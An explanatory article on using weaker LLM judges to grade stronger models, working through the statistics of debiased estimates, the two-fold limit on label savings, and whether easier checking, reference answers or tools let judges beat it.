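# When a weaker AI judge can out-score the model it grades: easier checking, reference answers and tools as ways past the two-fold limit on label savings

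## The two-fold limit on label savings and the premise it rests on

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator runs it on a set of tasks and measures the share of its answers that are correct. A script can sometimes check each answer against a stored one, but someone competent usually has to read a long proof or a piece of medical advice and decide whether it is correct. The evaluator treats this person's verdict, called a ground-truth label, as correct. These labels are the expensive part of the evaluation, so many evaluators have a second language model, the judge, mark each answer right or wrong for very little money. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

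The evaluator wants to know the model score *b*, the share of the evaluated model's answers that are truly correct. In a head-to-head comparison of chatbots, "correct" means that an expert prefers the model's response to a rival's, and in a safety test it means that the response is safe.

A judge's agreement rate is the share of answers on which its verdict matches the ground-truth label. The judge can err by passing a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or failing a correct one (a false rejection), and the two kinds of error rarely cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its pass rate equals the true score only for a model that is right 75% of the time. A model that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets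 84%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Collecting more verdicts reduces the noise in the pass rate but does not remove this bias.

Using a model's answers as the key can also distort rankings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, used the answers of Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Although Llama 3 70B gets about 79% of MMLU right, the resulting ranking was badly out of order. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers still routinely treat raw judge scores as estimates of model quality, without a correction or confidence interval.

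### How a debiased estimate works

The remedy, called prediction-powered inference, is to buy a small number of expert labels, use them to measure the judge's error, and subtract that error from the judge's average. Suppose the judge just described grades 10,000 answers from a model whose true score is 90%, and passes 84% of them. Experts then label 200 further answers, drawn at random from the same source. They find 178 correct (89%), while the judge passes 166 of the same 200 (83%). The judge is six points low on this sample, so the debiased estimate is 84 + 6 = 90%. Averaged over many repetitions, the method gives the true score however bad the judge is, because the judge's average error is the same on labelled and unlabelled answers.

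The estimate still has noise from two sources. The 10,000 verdicts vary by chance, which the evaluator can reduce cheaply by buying more of them. The 200-answer measurement of the judge's error also varies by chance, and extra verdicts don't reduce that variation.

In this example the second source is a problem because the judge disagrees with the experts on 12% of answers, while the model fails only 10% of its tasks. This makes the judge's error harder to estimate than the model's failure rate. The debiased estimate is therefore noisier than the labels-only estimate of 89%, and about as noisy as an estimate from 150 labels and no judge. The evaluator can avoid this loss by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, with the weight that minimizes the noise. Here that weight is about 0.4 on the debiased estimate, and the 200 labels then give the same precision as roughly 260 labels without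 the judge. The label-saving factor is the ratio of these two numbers of ground-truth labels, which is 1.3.

Dorner and his co-authors proved that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, no unbiased estimate built from the same random labels and verdicts is less noisy than the weighted one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, reach the same conclusion for large samples using different theory. They also show that even the unweighted debiased estimate is less noisy than the older Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates the judge's two error rates and solves for the true score.

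Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is noisier but stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the test set. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of head-to-head chatbot comparisons, they found no judge accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. With the right weight, by contrast, the weighted estimate cannot do worse than the labels alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also starts with few costly labels and many cheap verdicts, and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate itself.

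### The limit

How many labels the weighted estimate can save depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth. Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that if the agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the model score, the label-saving factor is at most 2, however many verdicts the judge gives. An evaluator who would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge then needs at least 500 with one. The theorem covers every unbiased estimate, provided that the evaluator draws the labelled answers at random, a condition made more explicit in a revised version of the paper.

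The lower condition, agreement of at least one half, is mild because the evaluator can reverse the verdicts of a judge that is wrong more often than right. The upper condition is more restrictive. A judge that passes every answer without reading it has an agreement rate exactly equal to the model score, yet its verdicts carry no information. The premise therefore requires the real judge to agree with the experts no more often than this one does. The limit applies to a judge with 95% agreement, for example, if the model it grades scores 96%.

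The theorem as stated cannot apply to a model that scores below one half, but the same argument works if "right" and "wrong" are swapped. The baseline is then a judge that marks every answer wrong, and the limit holds as long as agreement is no higher than 1 − *b*.

Even judges that meet the premise can fall well short of two-fold savings. The factor gets close to two only when agreement and model score are equal and both near 100%, and the judge makes no false acceptances. In the worked example, where the judge's agreement rate is 88% and the model's score is 90%, the factor is 1.3. Dorner et al. show that for any agreement rate from 0.5 up to just under 1, some patterns of error mean the judge saves no labels, even when its false acceptances and false rejections balance exactly. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about savings from a published agreement rate alone.

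The limit rises gradually as the judge makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model. The theorem's general version puts it at four-fold for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, and at 20-fold for one that makes a tenth as many. These are upper bounds, so a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model may still save few labels.

### Why the premise often holds

The premise makes sense given how the judge in the MMLU experiment grades. The judge answers each question itself and passes the evaluated model if the two chose the same option. Such a judge can grade only about as accurately as it can answer the questions. If each question had two options, its agreement rate would equal its own accuracy exactly, so a judge that scored lower than the evaluated model would automatically meet the premise.

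With four answer options, the judge's agreement with the correct grades can slightly exceed its own accuracy. When the judge and the model choose different wrong answers, the judge marks the model wrong and is right by luck. This happens only on questions the model gets wrong, and a strong model gets few wrong.

A weaker judge is even less useful when the stronger model solves every question the judge solves. The judge then wrongly rejects the model's answer to every question that only the model solves. On two-option questions, the judge gives the same wrong answer whenever the model is wrong, so it never catches a mistake. In that case the ceiling on the label-saving factor drops from 2 to 1.125, and the judge ranks a set of such models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but Dorner and his co-authors cite earlier work finding that a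 better classifier also tends to be better on most individual items.

### What the experiments found

The experiments use models from 2024 and earlier. For each pair of judge and evaluated model, the researchers measured how closely the judge's verdicts tracked the truth and computed the largest label-saving factor this would allow. An evaluator with a finite number of verdicts would get somewhat less.

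On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The label-savings factor exceeded two only when the flagship models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Otherwise it stayed below two, often well below, even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot responses to an open-ended prompt, GPT-4 replaced the experts for six models, and the factor came close to two for some of them but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model in the set graded the weakest.

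The researchers tried two variations that gave the judge a better chance of beating the two-fold limit. First, they split MMLU into its 57 subjects, in case a judge that is weaker overall was stronger in some of them. Savings did not exceed two-fold in any subject when GPT-4 graded two stronger models, but they did in six subjects when Claude graded the weaker GPT-4. Second, they replaced the correct-or-incorrect verdict with the probability that the judge, here Llama 3.1 405B, gave to the evaluated model's answer. Savings rose in every case. They slightly exceeded two-fold for Llama 3 70B, which is 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

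The theorem does not depend on which models are used, so the age of these models matters less than the choice of tasks. On the question-answering tests, the judge had to solve each question to grade it. Those results therefore confirm the limit where one would expect it to hold, but they provide almost no evidence about tasks where grading is different from answering and easier. More recent work also finds that a poor judge adds little. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, added verdicts from the small model GPT-4o mini to 200 human-labelled samples. The judge had a high false-acceptance rate, and large volumes of its verdicts could not replace even a modest amount of human labelling.

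### Ways past the premise

Dorner and his co-authors expect that savings could exceed two-fold for "tasks in which evaluation is substantially easier than the task itself", and where there is plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. They add that their theorem assumes uniform random sampling. An evaluator may instead choose which answers get the expensive label, and *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for doing so, though this does not change the quality of the judge.

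There are three ways to make the judge itself agree with the truth more often than the evaluated model is right:

- **Easier checking.** Some answers are much easier to check than to produce: somebody who could never factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors together.
- **Privileged information.** The evaluator can give the judge something the evaluated model never had, such as a reference answer, a rubric or a source document, and *what* to give it, and how much, is the subject of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026).
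- **Tools.** The judge can run code, search, or call a proof checker, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges of this kind, which build their verdicts through explicit checking where a passive judge works only from the context it receives.

Training a specialised evaluator cuts across all three, since one can train a judge with or without a reference answer or tools.

The evaluator has to decide whether, on this model's answers to this task, the agreement rate will exceed the model score by enough to matter. Neither number is known at the start. The evaluation is meant to find the model score, and the agreement rate generally changes with the model being evaluated, so a rate measured on last year's model may not carry over. A pilot sample of expert labels gives rough estimates of both, but with 200 labels and a score near 90%, the standard error on the score alone is about two points,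 which can easily be as large as the gap between the two numbers.

Getting the decision wrong does not bias the result, as long as the evaluator debiases with randomly drawn labels. An evaluator who plans for a five-fold saving and gets only a 1.3-fold one still has an unbiased estimate, but its confidence interval is about twice as wide as planned. An evaluator who assumes the two-fold limit on a task where it does not apply pays for expert labels that the judge could have replaced.

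## How accurate the judge must be to save more labels

The two-fold limit doesn't apply to a judge whose agreement rate is above the model score, but such a judge may still save fewer than half of the labels. For example, suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and a judge agrees with the experts on 85% of the model's answers. The agreement rate is 35 points above the model score, but if the judge's mistakes split evenly between false acceptances and false rejections, the label-saving factor is only 1.96. To calculate the label savings, the evaluator needs the model score and the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates.

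### The formula

Dorner and colleagues build the label-saving factor from three quantities:

- *b* is the model score.
- *p* is the share of the correct answers that the judge accepts, so 1 − *p* is its rate of false rejections.
- *q* is the share of the wrong answers that the judge rejects, so 1 − *q* is its rate of false acceptances.

These three fix the judge's pass rate *E*, the share of all answers that it accepts, rightly or wrongly:

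*E* = *bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)

The squared correlation *R* between the judge's verdicts and the truth is then

*R* = *b*(1 − *b*)(*p* + *q* − 1)² / (*E*(1 − *E*))

and the label-saving factor is at most 1/(1 − *R*).

*R* depends mainly on *p* + *q* − 1, which is the judge's pass rate on correct answers (*p*) minus its pass rate on wrong ones (1 − *q*). This difference is 0 for a judge that passes both at the same rate, whatever its agreement rate, and 1 for a perfect judge. The other terms, *b*(1 − *b*) and *E*(1 − *E*), are the variances of the truth and of the verdicts, and they scale *R* to between 0 and 1. An *R* of 0 gives a factor of 1, or no savings. An *R* of 0.5 gives a factor of 2, and 0.9 gives 10.

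Because the formula squares *p* + *q* − 1, a moderately good judge saves only a modest number of labels. If a judge grades 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones correctly, and the model scores 50%, then *R* is 0.36 and the factor is 1.56. The judge in the earlier worked example accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones, for a model that scores 90%. Its pass rate is 0.84 and its *R* is 0.24, which gives the factor of 1.3 found there.

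The judge sorts answers into two piles. Out of 1,000 answers, this judge accepts 840, of which 810 are correct, and rejects 160, of which 90 are correct. With enough verdicts, the evaluator knows the sizes of the piles almost exactly, but only expert labels can show how many answers in each pile are correct. The judge saves labels to the extent that each pile is purer, meaning closer to all correct or all wrong, than the whole set. Here the accepted pile is 96% correct, but the rejected pile is 56% correct, so a rejected answer is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

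Chen and colleagues show that, for right-or-wrong verdicts and unlimited unlabelled answers, the best weight in the weighted estimate is the share correct among accepted answers minus the share correct among rejected ones. In this example that is 0.96 − 0.56 = 0.4, the weight used earlier.

The factor 1/(1 − *R*) assumes an unlimited supply of verdicts. With *n* labelled answers and *N* further answers that only the judge has graded, Dorner and colleagues' derivation replaces *R* with *R*/(1 + *n*/*N*). This lowers the factor slightly for a weak judge and a lot for an accurate one. If a benchmark has 500 tasks and experts grade 50 answers while the judge grades the other 450, even a perfect judge gives a factor of only 10, because the evaluator has 500 correct verdicts instead of 50. A judge with an *R* of 0.9, which would give a ten-fold saving with unlimited verdicts, gives 5.3. Large savings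 therefore require a large pool of tasks as well as a good judge.

### False acceptances and false rejections

Judges with the same agreement rate can save quite different numbers of labels, depending on which mistakes they make. The figures in the following table are calculated from the formula, assuming unlimited verdicts, rather than measured.

| Model score | Agreement rate | The judge's mistakes | *p* | *q* | Label-saving factor |
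|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | all false acceptances | 100% | 50% | 1.90 |
| 90% | 95% | split evenly | 97.2% | 75% | 2.09 |
| 90% | 95% | all false rejections | 94.4% | 100% | 2.70 |
| 90% | 99% | all false acceptances | 100% | 90% | 9.10 |
| 90% | 99% | all false rejections | 98.9% | 100% | 9.90 |
| 50% | 85% | split evenly | 85% | 85% | 1.96 |
| 30% | 75% | all false acceptances | 100% | 64.3% | 1.54 |
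| 30% | 75% | all false rejections | 16.7% | 100% | 1.14 |

In the first row, the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, so the premise of the two-fold limit does not hold, yet the judge still saves slightly less than half of the labels. Its 5% error rate is large when only 10% of the answers are wrong. If all 50 of its mistakes per 1,000 answers are false acceptances, it misses half of the model's errors. It then accepts 950 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the evaluator has to use almost all the expert labels on those 950 to find out how many are wrong.

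If all 50 mistakes are false rejections, the judge accepts 850 answers, all of them correct. The only uncertainty is about the 150 rejected answers, of which 100 are wrong and 50 are correct. The experts have less to find out, so the factor rises to 2.70.

The formula simplifies for these two extreme judges. Let *e* be the judge's error rate, or 1 minus the agreement rate. When all mistakes are false rejections the factor is *b* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*e*, and when all are false acceptances it is (1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *b*)/*e*. The difference between them is 2*b* − 1 at any error rate, so it is never more than 1. The kind of mistake therefore matters a great deal to an evaluator who hopes to get from 1.9 to 2.7, but hardly at all to one who already has a nine-fold saving. When the model scores below one half, the difference is negative and false rejections reduce the saving more than false acceptances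 do, as the last two rows of the table show.

A judge that makes both kinds of mistake saves no more labels than the better of the two extremes, where all the mistakes are of one kind. It can do worse than both, since it leaves some uncertainty among the answers it marks right and among those it marks wrong. At a model score of 50% and an agreement rate of 85%, either extreme would give a 2.17-fold saving, compared with 1.96-fold for an even split of mistakes.

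Dorner and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that is easy to apply. If the judge does no worse than chance, meaning *p* + *q* is at least 1, *R* cannot exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*. A five-fold saving therefore requires the judge to accept at least 80% of correct answers and reject at least 80% of wrong ones, and a ten-fold saving requires at least 90% of each. When the model being graded is strong, the rejection rate is usually harder to check because wrong answers are scarce.

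They suggest the average of *p* and *q*, which they call balanced agreement, as a better summary than the agreement rate. It gives both an upper and a lower bound on *R*, and the lower bound is 4*b*(1 − *b*)(*p* + *q* − 1)². In their experiments, the actual savings fell between the bounds, much closer to the lower one.

A judge with fixed *p* and *q* also becomes less useful as the models it grades improve. If both are 95%, the agreement rate is 95% for every model, but the factor falls from 5.3 for a model that scores 50% to 2.5 at 90%, 1.8 at 95% and 1.3 at 98%. An evaluator who keeps the same judge for several generations of models therefore can't detect the shrinking savings from the agreement rate.

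### The bar is the majority baseline

The two-fold limit also holds with "right" and "wrong" swapped, so on a hard benchmark, where the evaluated model is wrong more often than right, the judge's accuracy has to exceed 1 − *b*. In the formula, the swap replaces *b* with 1 − *b* and *E* with 1 − *E* and exchanges *p* and *q*, but *R*, the label-saving factor and the agreement rate stay the same.

Whatever the model score, the judge's agreement rate has to be higher than the larger of *b* and 1 − *b*. This is the majority baseline, the agreement rate of a judge that always gives the more common verdict.

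On a benchmark where the model scores 30%, a judge must agree with the experts on more than 70% of answers for a saving above two-fold to be possible. A judge that accepts a random quarter of the answers agrees with the experts on 60% of them, because it is right on a quarter of the correct answers and three quarters of the wrong ones. Its agreement rate is twice the model's score, but its label-saving factor is exactly 1, so it saves no labels. On a hard benchmark, an agreement rate above the model's score is therefore no evidence that the judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

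Beating the baseline by a little isn't enough either. The next table gives the lowest agreement rate at which each saving is possible, again calculated from the formula. It assumes the judge makes only the most favourable kind of mistake, which is false rejections for a model that scores above one half and false acceptances for one that scores below.

| Model score | Majority baseline | Two-fold saving | Five-fold saving | Ten-fold saving |
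|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 83.8% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 83.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| 98% | 98% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

A judge needs higher agreement when its mistakes are less favourable, and the increase is largest for modest savings. When the model scores 90%, a judge that makes only false acceptances needs 95.3% agreement for a two-fold saving, while one that makes only false rejections needs 91.8%. For a ten-fold saving, both need about 99%.

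The gap between the baseline and the two-fold column is widest at a score of 50%, where the limit's premise is easiest to break but breaking it means least. Toward the bottom of the table the gap nearly closes, but the required accuracy becomes extreme. For a ten-fold saving on a model that scores 98%, the judge can make only about two mistakes in every 1,000 answers. The experts may well make more mistakes than that, and then their ground-truth labels would no longer be accurate enough to evaluate the judge.

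### How savings grow as the judge improves

If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε between 0 and 1, Dorner and colleagues' general bound limits the label-saving factor to 2/ε. The earlier four-fold and 20-fold ceilings are the cases ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the theorem requires that the model score and the agreement rate both be at least one half. If the model scores below one half, the same swap of labels applies, and the judge's error rate is compared with the share of answers the model gets right.

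The attainable factor is much lower. For right-or-wrong verdicts and a model that scores above one half, the best judge is one with no false acceptances. Substituting *e* = ε(1 − *b*) into the expression for that judge gives a ceiling of *b*(1 + 1/ε). At ε = 0.5 this is 3*b*, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can give at most a three-fold saving, or 2.7 when the model scores 90%. At ε = 0.1 the ceiling is 11*b*, or 9.9 for the same model, which is about half the bound of 20.

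The gap comes from the way the proof works. Dorner and colleagues first convert each verdict into a probability, the share of answers with that verdict that are actually correct. They then define a "soft" error, the average probability that the converted verdict assigns to the wrong outcome. This soft error is twice the mean squared error of the converted verdict, and *R* equals 1 minus that squared error divided by *b*(1 − *b*). If the soft error is at least ε times the model's own error rate, *R* is at most 1 − ε/2, which gives the bound of 2/ε.

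The argument up to this point is nearly tight. It also covers judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, with ε measured by the soft error. For judges that give plain verdicts, it becomes looser when the evaluator measures ε by counting mistakes, because an accurate judge's soft error is nearly twice its plain error rate. The judge with 99% agreement and only false rejections, for example, has a plain error rate of 1% and a soft error of 1.8%. The factor of 2 in the bound therefore mostly cancels.

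When the judge is accurate, evaluators can estimate the label-saving factor well enough for planning by dividing the model's error rate by the judge's. The factor is a little lower if the judge's mistakes are mostly false acceptances. An evaluator who wants to cut 1,000 expert labels to 100 needs a judge that makes about a tenth as many mistakes as the model.

### What judges have achieved

Lee and colleagues provide a test of whether real judges get past the two-fold limit, although they designed it for a different estimate. They asked when the Rogan–Gladen correction, given unlimited verdicts, is less noisy than an estimate from expert labels alone. From the variances, the correction's label-saving factor is *R*/(1 − *R*), which is one less than the weighted estimate's factor. The correction therefore beats expert labels alone exactly when the weighted estimate would save more than half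 of them. This means their map of where the correction beats expert labels also shows where judges get past the two-fold limit.

A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85.4% of the time to meet their condition, and even then it does so only for models with scores in a middle range. A judge that is right 90% of the time meets it for scores between about 17% and 83%. If a model scores between 83% and 90%, this judge agrees with the experts more often than the model is right but still saves less than half of the labels.

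On Chatbot Arena, seven recent models fell short of the accuracy needed for a label-saving factor above 2 when they judged comparisons between the small model Alpaca-13B and other models. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to instructions that is described as an easier task, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, though this doesn't show how far above 2 its factor was. The result suggests that the task can matter more than the judge's strength.

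Chen and colleagues measured *p* and *q* for two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals. With GPT-5.2 as judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rival, *p* was 0.82 and *q* was 0.64. Claude's true win rate against Gemini was 49.6%, so the formula gives an agreement rate of 73% and a label-saving factor of 1.28, the best in the set. Against Qwen3-235B, both judges had *p* + *q* = 1.14, which gives a factor of about 1.02. Each pair of rates comes from only 41 to 49 human votes, so the figures are rough.

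They also report that, over 1,000 random splits of the data, the weighted estimate's 90% confidence intervals averaged between 0.27 and 0.30 in width. A textbook interval from 41 to 49 votes with no judge would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the verdicts did not visibly improve precision.

These judges were not unusually bad for the task. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 pick winners in comparisons like those on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and its picks matched the human choice 68.3% of the time. For a model that wins half of its comparisons, that rate allows label savings of at most a factor of 1.29, or 1.16 if the errors split evenly. The paper also trains a classifier to predict, from the prompt and the two responses, which of the judge's picks will match the human's, which may help an evaluator set aside the least reliable verdicts.

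Dorner and colleagues reviewed older applications of prediction-powered inference and found that these also less than doubled the effective sample size, and rarely increased it by more than 50%. An early version of the method from 2018, which used automatic text-similarity metrics instead of a language model, gained about 10%.

Accepting some bias can make estimates from a small set of labels slightly more accurate, since the formula covers only unbiased estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses the expert labels to work out a plausible range for the judge's two error rates, then keeps the estimate within that range. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% against comparable methods. When the method also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, the error fell by up to about 30% against the strongest alternative, with the largest gains where labels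 were scarcest. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels, if the error is inversely proportional to their number. This is useful for a small evaluation, but it adds to what the judge's accuracy already allows and doesn't remove the need for an accurate judge.

Most of these measurements come from preference comparisons, where large savings are unlikely. The ground truth in Chatbot Arena is a single user's vote, and two users who see the same pair of responses may well vote differently. This unpredictability limits how often any judge can agree with the votes. A low factor there may therefore reflect noisy labels as much as a weak judge, and it is little evidence about tasks where an answer is plainly right or wrong and someone can check it.

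## Finding out whether the task is easier to check than to solve

A judge that grades an answer by working out its own can grade only about as accurately as it solves the task, which is why weaker judges stay under the two-fold limit on tests such as MMLU. Without outside help, a weaker judge can beat the majority baseline only if checking an answer takes less skill than producing one, a property researchers call verification asymmetry. Tasks differ greatly in how much easier they are to check than to solve, and a judge doesn't automatically benefit from the difference.

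### Why checking can be easier

To solve a Sudoku, you have to find one arrangement of digits among an enormous number, usually by trying candidates and backing out of dead ends. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the starting digits are unchanged.

The logic puzzle 3SAT has the same structure. A formula consists of clauses, and each clause lists three conditions on true-or-false variables. The solver must choose values so that at least one condition in every clause holds. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible choices. Checking one choice against 200 clauses takes at most 600 lookups.

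In both puzzles, the question states everything that a correct answer has to satisfy. The solver searches among many candidates, while the checker tests one candidate against the stated constraints and doesn't need to know how the solver found it. The judge still has to check accurately. If it wrongly reports a violation in one satisfied clause per thousand, it will reject about 18% of the correct answers to a 200-clause formula.

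*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) gives less formal examples. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly check whether the site works. Answering a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, may require visiting hundreds of websites, but a direct search can often show whether a proposed answer fits.

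Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but testing it on a population would take years.

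Wei also notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or test cases, can make checking easier. This section is about judges that have neither and see only the question and the answer.

He also proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiable tasks have an agreed right answer, a check that takes seconds and can run on many answers at once, little noise in the verdict, and a way to rank answers by quality. If he is right that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, models will approach perfect scores soonest on the tasks that are easiest to check. This is a problem for the evaluator because the majority baseline rises with the score.

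At the other extreme, a script can check a Sudoku grid, so the check needs neither an expert nor an AI judge. Easier checking saves expert labels only on tasks between these extremes, where the check is easy for a reader but not for a script, and the evaluated model still fails fairly often.

### Why checking is not easier in general

Examples like Sudoku are hand-picked. The belief that checking is easier than solving comes largely from the study of NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers widely believe, but haven't proven, that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. We can't infer anything from this about problems outside NP.

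Some tasks are easier to solve than to check. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes to get a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two.

In these cases the producer chooses the instance, and the checker has to handle whatever it is given. Checking is hardest when "correct" means that there is no flaw anywhere and the producer may have hidden one. Because an attacker needs only one hole, a reviewer has to consider the whole program to certify that it is secure.

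One reply is that the checker can refuse unclear work. If you ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one you get does, you can ask for one that obviously halts, or for a proof. That works when you are delegating, but an evaluator has to grade the answer the model gave. The evaluator can get the same benefit only by changing the task so that an unclear or unjustified answer counts as wrong, as olympiad graders do. The score then measures clear justification as well as correctness, which may not be what the evaluator wants.

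When a question has one right answer, checking can't be much harder than solving, because a checker can ignore the proposed answer, solve the problem itself and compare. But the two-fold limit applies to a judge that works this way, so this method doesn't help an evaluator who wants larger savings. It also fails for open-ended tasks such as writing proofs, where having your own correct proof doesn't tell you whether a different one is correct.

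Confirming a flaw can be much easier than finding one. A security hole may take weeks to discover but minutes to confirm, so a judge could rely on a second model to look for flaws. This would help it reject more wrong answers, but it wouldn't tell the judge when to stop looking, because failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that there isn't one. It's also unclear how reliably people or models can confirm a flaw in a complicated argument, even with help. Juries hear lawyers attack each other's reasoning and still reach unreliable verdicts, although there could be other reasons for that.

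For grading, I think the sceptical argument is right that there is no general rule, but it overstates the problem for ordinary benchmarks, where the model usually has no reason to hide a flaw. The argument does imply that a judge's errors should be mostly false acceptances, because a judge that has to rule out every flaw will tend to miss some. The experiments on proofs also found this.

### The experiment that settles a case

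You can test whether a task is easier to check than to solve with a set of problems with known answers and two models, one stronger than the other. Both models solve the problems and get a score. The weaker model then grades the stronger model's answers without seeing the key. If its agreement rate is above the majority baseline, the premise of the two-fold limit fails for this pair, and the formula for the label-saving factor gives the saving.

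Published studies rarely report how well a weaker judge grades a stronger model. Many have a model check its own answers, so the judge is never weaker than the model it grades. Others average over many pairs of models, combining pairs where the judge is weaker with pairs where it is stronger.

Most also use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or report balanced accuracy, which is the balanced agreement described earlier (the average of *p* and *q*). This is a sensible way to compare judges, but it leaves out the model score, which an evaluator must account for before drawing conclusions about labels.

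### Puzzles and maths compared with recall

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran the broadest comparison of tasks. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Each judge received a problem and another model's answer, reasoned about the answer, and marked it correct or incorrect.

Their main measure is "verifier gain", the share of correct answers in the accepted pile minus the share in the whole set, which is the model's score. It estimates how much a model would improve if it kept producing answers until the judge accepted one.

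Verifier gain was higher on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and AIME (a high-school math competition). It was lower on MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and CSQA (commonsense knowledge). Lu and colleagues explain that judging an answer on the last three takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one.

They also put matrix multiplication among the tasks without a shortcut. A shortcut exists in principle, since you can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results, but it helps a judge only if the judge uses it.

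Verifier gain is a good guide to the type of task but a poor guide to label savings, because it doesn't measure how many of the rejected answers are correct. Suppose a model scores 50%, and a judge accepts a tenth of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Every accepted answer is correct, so the gain is 50 points, the highest possible for this model. But the judge rejects 95% of all answers, nearly half of which are correct, so the label-saving factor is only 1.06.

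The results are also averages. Lu and colleagues group them by whether the judge is the model being graded, another model from its family or a model from a different family, but don't report weaker judges of stronger models separately. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different family. In a subset of 12 models, judges accepted more wrong answers when the other model's solutions resembled their own, which also matters when testing a judge.

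Strong reasoning models benefited least from checking their own work, probably because they already do it while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of the Qwen3 models and 73% of those of the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The study didn't directly test what this means for outside judges, but a model that checks its own Sudoku grid before answering has already removed many of the mistakes a judge would find easily. The mistakes that remain are fewer and probably harder to spot.

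### When a weaker judge grades a stronger model

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, come closest to the experiment described above. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model answered the problems and also judged the answers of all 15 models, without a reference answer. The problems included 2,347 in maths, 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 901 in reasoning about text. The results form a grid, with judges and evaluated models both ordered by how well they solve the problems, so readers can look directly at the cases where weaker judges grade stronger models.

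The results in that part of the grid are discouraging. Most judges reliably accepted correct answers, especially from stronger models, but they rejected wrong answers from those models much less often. In maths, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three domains and for nearly every judge.

Dorner and colleagues' bound limits a judge that rejects only 17% of wrong answers to a label-saving factor of at most 1.2, whatever the model's score. The true figure could differ somewhat, because Zhou and colleagues measured rejection only on problems that each of the 15 models got wrong at least once, which are probably harder than average.

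To find the cause, they had another model examine the solutions. Weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the final solution looked well built. Errors became harder to see as the evaluated models got stronger, even though the models weren't trying to deceive anyone.

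On harder problems, judges rejected more correct answers, while their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. Case studies suggested that the judges were solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On the hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of false rejections.

A maths problem may have an easy check, but a judge that solves the problem from scratch isn't using that check. Its accuracy then depends on how well it can solve the problem, which is the situation the two-fold limit describes.

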